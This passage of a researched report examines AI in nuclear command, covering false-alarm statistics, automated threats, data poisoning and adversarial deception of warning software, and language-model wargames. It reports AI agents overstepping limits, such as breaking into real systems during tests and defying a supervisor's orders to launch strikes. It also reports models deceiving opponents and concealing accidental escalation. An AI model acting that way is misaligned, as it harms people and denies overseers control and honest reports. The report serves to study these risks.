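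The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public. In its automated version, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, dropped that statement to make the test harder. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both forms of the explicit threat in random order. The table shows what automation added to an explicit nuclear threat.

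| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | Up 0.56 points; not significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Up; "strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up, but not significant | Up 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of an accidental strike | Up about 13 points | Up | Up 1.61 points; not significant |

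The MPs' answers matter most because politicians would make the real decision. Automation made the MPs about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Putin, even though it did not noticeably change their estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons, which was about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

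Making the threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it did. Compared with a vague threat, an explicit one with humans in control raised their opposition to defiance by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. The automated threat raised it by 0.56 points over the same baseline, so about 70% of the effect came without automation. Explicit threats also had drawbacks, since in the first experiment they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

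These results are limited evidence about a real crisis. The participants were all British, nobody's life was at stake, and 117 people are too few to detect small effects reliably. The scenario also has Russia using automation to protect a conquest, so we can learn little from it about whether an American system would deter a first strike. Most importantly, participants in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated group also read that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove to a suspicious enemy that its system was on without revealing how to disable it.

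Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, but they treat their findings as a warning that other governments may be tempted to. The difficulty with the American proposal is that a president who can switch from manual to automatic can presumably switch back, and an adversary who knows this can still try to outlast him. Removing the switch would make the threat more believable, but the president would then have no way to stop a launch after a false alarm.

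## What is the case against automating more of the chain?

Few people want an automatic launch system, which would act on a false alarm. False alarms are also a problem for software that only warns and advises. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm from even an excellent detector will be false.

### Why most alarms are false

Some illustrative numbers show the problem. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days, we should expect about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm means a real attack only about 1% of the time:

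0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

If a second detector of the same quality is added, and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, but about 98% of attacks will still set off both. When both sound, the attack is real about 99% of the time, which is why the two-sensor rule is so valuable. A single detector could match that only if it raised a false alarm about once in 270,000 years.

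The second detector helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first detector's, and they may not be if one AI model processes both signals. The table shows what happens as the two signals share more of their false alarms.

| Share of false alarms common to both signals | False double alarms per million days | Chance that a double alarm is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 99% |
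| 1% | 1 | 49% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| All | 100 | 1% |

If the two systems share just 1% of their false alarms, a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. The officers would see the same thing on their screens in every row, two signals that appear to confirm each other.

How likely an attack seemed before the alarm sounded matters just as much. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. A single alarm from the same detector would then mean a real attack about 91% of the time. That figure is sound if their estimate is right, but the estimate would depend partly on intelligence summaries. An AI summary that made an accident look like an attack could raise their estimate and lead them to believe the next false alarm.

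AI might also reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings.

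If such software made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% of alarms from a single detector would come from real attacks, instead of 1%. That would help, but a second independent detector would help much more. This is therefore a stronger argument against merging the signals in one model than against using AI for warning at all. For example, a model that only looked for faulty equipment would keep the two signals separate.

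Requiring two alarms doubles the share of missed attacks from 1% to 2%. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists fewer missed attacks among the possible benefits of automation, since an undetected first strike is more likely to succeed. For the United States, though, a missed warning would mainly endanger the missiles in silos, while acting on a false one could start a nuclear war.

### Training and testing without a nuclear war

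Engineers also have no data from a real nuclear war on which to train a model. Geist and Lohn (2018) raise this objection in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They also give the best reply, which is that simulations, war games and exercises could fill some of the gap, and that people have no experience of nuclear war either.

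The lack of experience matters more for some tasks than for others. In a study of military AI and nuclear escalation, SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, contrasts predictions based on physical laws with guesses about intentions. Software can predict where a missile will land because the same physics applies in tests and in war. It may fail to predict whether an enemy moving its missiles is preparing to attack or trying to scare its opponent into backing down.

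SIPRI also argues that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. This seems too strong for language models, which can easily list reasons to distrust a warning, including Petrov's own. But nobody knows how reliably they would raise the right doubt in a real crisis, or whether they would raise so many doubts that officers would learn to ignore them.

Testing cannot easily show whether an AI model would be reliable in a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that several specialists at a meeting of more than 60 in Washington that February described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model that summarised 1,000 routine reports perfectly might still fail on the first report of a nuclear explosion.

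Rare failures also take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. They could work faster with simulated data, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. If engineers updated the model, the old version's record would no longer prove how the new version behaves.

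The present system has never passed such a test either. But engineers can inspect its fixed rules and test its components one at a time, which they cannot do nearly as well with a large learned model. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games essential but insufficient.

### Confident errors and hidden reasons

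Language models can hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods confidently, as one did in 2026 about the Chinese ship's cargo. SIPRI argues that even accurate software can push leaders towards escalation through its layout and wording, without recommending anything. SIPRI also warns that people may overestimate a system's abilities because they can talk to it in ordinary language.

Errors can also grow as they pass from one model to another, which Shanahan calls a cascading effect. Suppose an intelligence model generates a report that an enemy's missiles "may be fuelled". A second model records them as "fuelled" because its database has no field for "may be". A third produces a briefing for the president's advisers in which the enemy has fuelled its missiles and could launch in minutes. Each model makes at most a small change, but together the changes present a possibility as fact and give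 the advisers a reason to hurry.

A good staff officer would ask how anyone knew the missiles were fuelled. If that claim came through a chain of models, the answer may be hard to find in the few minutes available. SIPRI points out that users may not have time to check an output even if they fully understand the system that produced it.

A language model can write an explanation of its answer in seconds, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. People cannot always explain their judgements either, and their accounts can be wrong, but an officer's colleagues know her and can ask which sensor site she telephoned. Links to the original reports would help staff check a factual claim, such as the one about fuel. They would help much less with a claim that an attack was 70% likely, because no single report contains that number.

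### Deception, poisoning and hacking

In a nuclear crisis, unlike when a driver asks for a route, an enemy wants the software to fail. Geist and Lohn therefore treat deception as a separate problem from ordinary error.

An enemy might corrupt a model's training data years before a crisis, a tactic known as data poisoning. An insider or a hacker could replace or alter the files. The enemy could also set a false precedent through its own behaviour. It could move its missile launchers in the same alarming way during every annual exercise, so that a model learned to treat the movement as harmless, and then one year attack.

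Other tricks work on a model that has finished training. Researchers have made image-recognition software put images in whatever category they chose by changing the images too slightly for people to see. Geist and Lohn imagine a nuclear version, in which an enemy finds a pattern of launches that the software classifies as safe while the missiles are on their way. The enemy might not need access to the software to find such a pattern.

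This evidence comes from image recognition up to 2018, so it is a poor guide to how easily anyone could fool a modern warning system. An enemy would also be taking an enormous risk, because it could not test the trick on the real system first. But the attempt could be disastrous for both countries even if the trick failed. Geist and Lohn worry that an enemy might attack if it merely believed it could avoid retaliation. American testers can look for weaknesses by attacking their own models, but they can try only the attacks they think of.

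Enemies can deceive people too. Shanahan warns that they could fake audio or video of a leader's statements during a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation aimed at particular officials. The United States would face that danger even if it kept AI out of its own command posts, and it might want software to help detect the fakes.

AI also gives hackers more to attack. SIPRI describes attacks that corrupt a model's results, extract secret data from it or stop it from working at a critical moment. An agent that reads every message queue on a command aircraft would be an especially attractive target, because an intruder could use it to change what the whole staff saw. But AI can also help defenders find weaknesses in their networks. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the lower-risk uses, and engineers could do much of the work on test copies of the software,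 disconnected from the live system.

### Dependence on a supplier

The US government ran the project that built its first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI, mostly for commercial customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models. For example, an engineer might not know that a message recalling bombers must go to the top of every list, and an officer might not know that rewording a question slightly can change a model's answer.

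Suppliers also have a commercial reason to recommend more automation. Scale AI argued for it in January 2026, a month before winning the E-4C contract. Its paper, *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), complains that military plans take two years to write and are often obsolete when printed. It proposes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight and act "at speeds no human staff can match".

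Tadross and Jonker also want to move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". "On the loop" usually means that a person supervises a system and can step in, but does not approve each action. They are writing about military planning and command in general, not nuclear weapons. Applying their proposal to a nuclear command post would be hard to reconcile with General Cotton's promise to keep a human in the loop.

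A supplier might also withdraw or change its terms. The Federation of American Scientists cites the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as a warning of what can happen when industry and government disagree. Suppliers of ordinary aircraft parts pose the same risk, and a model installed on an aircraft would keep running after a dispute with its maker. But the Air Force might be unable to repair the model without the company's training data and engineers, and would then have to choose between using a model with known faults and having no model.

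### Agents that exceed their instructions

Agents can do more damage than a program that only writes summaries, because they take actions. Shanahan thinks they pose "enormous risks" to nuclear operations. He expects it to be far harder to enforce limits on an agent than to direct it towards a task, and designers cannot list every unwanted way an agent might complete that task.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. In the most serious cases, agents in cybersecurity tests broke into real organisations' computer systems, which the companies had not intended them to attack.

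These incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent on the E-4C would misbehave. The agents were doing hacking tasks and found a way to reach outside computers. An agent that sorted messages on an aircraft would probably run on a smaller model, and a properly isolated network would give it no route to the internet.

However, isolation works only if people set it up correctly. The companies' tests had boundaries too, and in 1979 test data unexpectedly reached NORAD's live displays. Isolation also limits where an agent can act but does not change how it pursues a goal. And a command aircraft cannot be completely isolated, because its purpose is to communicate with leaders, bases and other command posts.

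An agent could exceed its instructions without leaving its own network. Suppose the staff tell it to make sure no message waits more than five minutes for a reply, and it starts sending acknowledgements on their behalf. A missile base then reports that it has lost contact with two launch crews. The agent replies within five minutes, and the base assumes an officer is dealing with the problem, although nobody on the aircraft has read the report.

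Designers could prevent this failure by giving the agent no means of sending messages. This would make the agent safer but less useful, since the appeal of agents is that they can finish a job without waiting for a person to act. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for support work gradually takes on riskier functions. Staff who found an agent reliable at drafting acknowledgements would have a reason to let it send them.

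### Compared with tired people and old machines

Most of these failures have counterparts in the present system. Officers misread reports, old equipment sends false warnings, and spies deceive analysts. A fair test of AI would therefore measure whether it makes the whole system better or worse, not whether it ever fails.

The case against automating more of the chain depends on whether people still judge the evidence for themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff accept 1 false alarm in 10 as real, while a new model accepts 1 in 20. Replacing the staff with the model would halve the errors. If both had to agree and their errors were independent, the rate would fall to 1 in 200. But if the staff accepted whatever the model reported, the rate would be 1 in 20, the same as for the model alone, and the staff would only appear to provide a second check.

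Geist and Lohn expect AI eventually to make fewer errors than the people it assists or replaces, which would make nuclear war less likely. The specialists at their workshops thought the riskiest time would come just after a new capability arrived, before its users understood its limits. This risk is an argument for introducing new capabilities slowly and in peacetime. Shanahan also accepts that people will always be highly fallible, but he does not think AI is therefore always the right answer.

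The public cannot make the comparison for the E-4C because the Air Force has published no error rates for the agents or for a battle staff working without them. The Air Force could measure both by giving the same simulated crisis to two staffs, one with the agents and one without. The test would show whether the agents helped, but only in the kinds of crisis its designers had imagined.

### The fear of a first strike

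AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made an error. Countries with nuclear weapons deter a first strike by making sure some of their weapons would survive it, so they hide missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. If AI helped an enemy find those weapons, their owner might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

Geist and Lohn set out this argument after three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. They stressed that a tracking system only has to seem capable to cause fear. A system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that does, because neither side can be sure what would happen in a war. In the late 1980s, an American research project was already exploring how to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

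An attacker that finds a mobile missile may still fail to destroy it, because the truck can drive away while a weapon is on its way. In RAND's modelling, even with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from close by could do it, but moving weapons that close would alarm the other side, and the chance to use them might last only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggest that countries could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

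Fear of losing mobile missiles can also make false alarms more dangerous. Geist and Lohn argue that Russia moved back towards large missiles in silos partly because it worried about American tracking. It would be under more pressure to launch these missiles on a warning, so better American tracking could make a false alarm in Russia more dangerous to the United States.

SIPRI warned in 2020 that the pursuit of military AI could harm relations between nuclear powers even before any of them used it for nuclear purposes. In a 2025 study, it added that the danger is greater for countries with small arsenals, such as Pakistan, India and North Korea. It also said that concern about American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Large and varied arsenals should remain fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker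 that used AI to find them would still need many weapons to destroy them.

Recent work on submarines supports this more reassuring view. Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He finds that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, really improves detection, and only incrementally. He concludes that none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today.

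The attacker also has to find nearly all of the submarines at the same time. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the enemy has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. Even at 95% per submarine, the chance is about 60%, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* makes a similar argument about missiles on land, which their owners can protect with decoys, camouflage, tunnels and movement at night.

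AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. It points out that mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker has accurate and current positions, and that missile defences might stop some of the surviving weapons, so the attacker might not need a perfect first strike. This is a reason to watch for a large lead in AI combined with better sensors and missile defences, but no country is known to have what such an attacker would need. Countries can also get better at hiding their launchers. Geist and Lohn note that a country confident of fooling its enemy's tracking software might stop fearing a first strike.

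Ordinary military systems can cause the same fear by accident. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI to hack such a satellite during a conventional war, perhaps to protect its conventional missiles, American leaders might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

Speed makes these misunderstandings harder to correct. Tadross and Jonker compare agents to a chess player who makes three moves for every one by the opponent. At the Washington meeting in 2026, one panellist argued that delay can help prevent escalation by giving diplomats time to talk. Both could be right in different situations. A faster staff can give the president more time to think, but an enemy that sees American forces reacting within seconds may feel it has less time.

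There is no sign that Scale AI's agents will help to find submarines or missiles. They could still alarm rivals, because Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a country is adding AI to nuclear command could be destabilising. Russian and Chinese planners know that the Air Force is buying agents for the E-4C but not what the agents will do. They might guess that the software will help American leaders survive an attack and respond carefully, or that it will help them plan a first strike. Secrecy makes the agents harder to hack, but it also stops the Air Force from reassuring rivals that the agents won't help plan a first strike.

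## What do experiments show about models and people in simulated crises?

In most of the published experiments, a language model plays a national leader in a simulated crisis and chooses what the country does. No country is known to let a model choose whether to use nuclear weapons. The games are still relevant to decision support, because a model that tends to choose force as a leader might also favour it when drafting options for a battle staff. Other experiments test how readily people accept a machine's advice.

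### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in simulations that involved invasions and cyberattacks. The nations could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, among other actions.

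All five models in a study by Rivera and colleagues escalated early in the game, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper that reviews the study. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike, and some entered arms races. The researchers found no reliable pattern in when the sudden escalations happened. With nuclear weapons, this unpredictability matters more than the models' average behavior because a single strike could be catastrophic.

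*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Each team made two moves and could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest, the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on which model played and on whether it simulated a discussion among the players or only stated the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' different backgrounds.

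Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are a poor guide to what an agent on the E-4C would do, but later models have shown the same problems. The position paper reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, which stronger reasoning did not prevent.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

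In the most detailed study so far, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor at King's College London, set three leading models of the time against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

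On each turn, a model chose from 30 actions arranged on an "escalation ladder", a term the strategist Herman Kahn used in the 1960s for the steps between a diplomatic dispute and all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. The table shows some of these actions.

| Value | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
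| 0 | Return to start line | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | Fight an all-out war without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Make several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
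| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Prepare a strategic strike and offer a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centres |

In each turn, the model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a signal announcing what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides decided at the same time, and each learned the other's signal and action only after the turn.

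In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was a crisis over an alliance in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond 125 in 40 turns. The count is slightly too broad, because 850 and 950 are threats. Payne reports three occasions on which a model made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, the true share would still be 81%, rather than 95%. News coverage also included a different 95% figure. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling, and in Payne's results both sides signalled in 95% of games.

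No model chose any of the eight actions below zero, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the start line, which made up 6.9% of all actions. When the models de-escalated, they used less force without making concessions.

The three models played very differently. Each model has 14 sides in the table because it played one side in 12 games against the other models and both sides in one game against itself.

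| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Sides that reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Sides that reached 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Sides that reached 1000 | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was the least predictable and the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 was restrained in some games and extremely aggressive in others.

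### Signals and actions

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200 on the ladder. Claude went further than it had signaled 70% of the time when the action was between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time when it was above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

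Part of the pattern may come from the scale. The conventional actions are at most 10 points apart, while most of the nuclear ones are 75 to 150 apart. A model that announced a limited border incursion (50) and then bombed targets deep inside the enemy's territory (90) would count as matching its signal, but one that announced a single nuclear strike (450) and then hit a base in the enemy's homeland (575) would not, even though it went only one step up. Counting the steps between signal and action would give a fairer comparison.

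The models' wording could also influence a battle staff. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read that description in a list of options might take the strikes for the moderate choice.

Payne's games also tested forecasting, which military staff might want from a model. The predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time for Claude, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. They were worst when an opponent changed its behaviour, and a forecaster with that weakness is of little use for nuclear warning. Late in one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 kept threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes that turn.

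### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had an announced deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win. The deadline affected GPT-5.2 most. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game was 175, and it reached 450 in only 17% of cases. With a deadline, its typical highest action was 900, and it reached at least 450 every time. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

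Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training had given it a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. He concedes that he cannot prove this from outside the company. He also concedes the experiment does not isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines had different stories. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included a threat to overthrow the government and a warning that the enemy was about to strike first. These would be reasons to escalate even without a deadline. Running each story with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

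The evidence is still enough to show that tests under calm conditions can mislead. GPT-5.2 would have seemed the safest of the three models to anyone who saw only the open-ended games.

### Accidents in the game

Strategic nuclear war broke out in three instances, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and the game raised the action to 1000. Payne had included random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model took an action of 125 or higher, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would raise it by one to three steps. These accidents, which could only escalate the conflict, happened in 18 of the 21 games.

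*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this two-to-one result. The title would be accurate as a description of the study, but the result is not evidence about real accidents, since Payne set the frequency of accidents in the game himself. The models' reactions are more informative. When a model's action was an accident, the game informed it privately and prompted it to consider disclosing this, but no model ever told its opponent. In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers compared what different command posts were seeing. Staff who relied on a model to draft messages in a crisis would need it to admit mistakes quickly.

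### Did the models escalate, or did the game make them?

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. On each turn, the side with the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. Threats against cities count in full only after either side has used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. A concession therefore loses territory and brings no reward, which may be why no model made one.

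The instructions also push the models toward escalation. The first-strike scenario includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival scenario includes "all options must be considered". One leader's profile describes him as unpredictable and cunning, with a high tolerance for risk. Following these instructions shows that a model can play a role, but it may behave differently when an officer asks it to compare three options.

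In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result from a different game. Their models led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, set their own goals, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

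This suggests that a goal can matter more than an arsenal. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the missing goals or the missing menu explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one crisis, varying only those two features, which would be cheap compared with a war game for human players.

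Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that far less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. This is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing the training text.

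Models behaved differently under identical rules, so the game cannot fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 did not go beyond signalling when it played the alliance crisis against itself, but Claude and Gemini reached 850 in 16 turns of the same crisis. The training texts cannot fully explain the results either, because League and Dawson's models became aggressive when only the instructions changed.

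Panda and Reddie object more broadly that these games provide evidence about language models, not human leaders. They are right, so Payne's results do not predict how a real crisis would go. Someone buying a language model does need evidence about language models, but the buyer wants an adviser, and the models in these games played the person being advised.

### A benchmark from Scale AI's own staff

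In August 2026, six months after Scale AI won the E-4C contract, four of its employees and three researchers at CSIS published a test of models' answers on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure. They asked eight models each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

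In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

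This figure isn't directly comparable to Payne's 95%, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two choices each. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. Differences in scoring and in the stories could account for much of the rest of the gap.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying for decision support, because an officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did this most often, in 42% of cases.

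Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, and a lower value would generally make the answers more consistent. More consistent answers are not necessarily better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. The difference may be reasonable, since countries have different doctrines, and a quarter of a sample of answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It could also reflect a stereotype. If a staff used a model to predict what North Korea would do, the model might forecast a nuclear threat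 because of the country's name, regardless of what was in the reports. Sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike changed the share less, by at most 8 percentage points.

The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching was always the winning move. All of them saw the same nine rounds of history, and only the language changed. Some recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use but played once Touchent called it a game. A refusal in a simple test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a different setting.

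Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no correct answers and no comparison with human experts, and that the models could not ask for more information, consult allies or attach conditions. When a small sample of the escalation questions offered "none of the above", models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or qualify them.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, although the data are public and the results are unfavorable to the models. The benchmark tested general-purpose models from other companies, not Scale AI's agents. Its authors write that any system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs an independent evaluation. By that standard, the benchmark is not evidence that the E-4C's agents are safe or unsafe.

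### How people treat a machine's advice

The effect of a model's recommendation depends on the people who read it. They may tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias, or to reject its advice even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias and aversion to AI. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz also worked on the British survey experiments about automated nuclear threats.

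If this holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking an agent's work, because they would gain confidence before judgement. But the participants were ordinary adults, and their task had a right answer. They could also look again at the picture of an aircraft, whereas an officer who reads that an attack is "probable" has no such picture to check.

Officers may also differ from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with civilians, and hypothesizes that the cadets are more prone to automation bias. It also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

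A more accurate tool can mislead staff less often overall, even if they trust it more and catch fewer of its errors, but it can mislead them more often in an unfamiliar crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong 5% of the time and staff catch half of its errors, so 2.5% of its outputs mislead them. A better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but staff have come to trust it and catch only one error in ten, so 0.9% of its outputs mislead them. If a crisis unlike anything in the better model's training raises its error rate to 5%, and staff still catch one error in ten, 4.5% of its outputs mislead them, nearly twice the worse model's 2.5%.

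No published experiment appears to have compared how nuclear officers handle a simulated crisis with and without a language model's advice. In the closest recent war game, reported in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russian side run by ChatGPT, which was instructed to weigh its goals, its institutions and the risk of escalation on every turn. A game like this can give officers practice against an unfamiliar opponent, but it does not measure whether they would follow a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues list that question as future work.

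Payne sees the advice models give as the real issue. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already help to shape human strategists' discussions.

### What a buyer can learn from this

These experiments are useful mainly as a guide to testing, because they can't show whether Scale AI's agents would push a staff towards escalation. The most basic lesson is to test the finished system with its own instructions and data, since something as small as a stated goal may alter the outcome.

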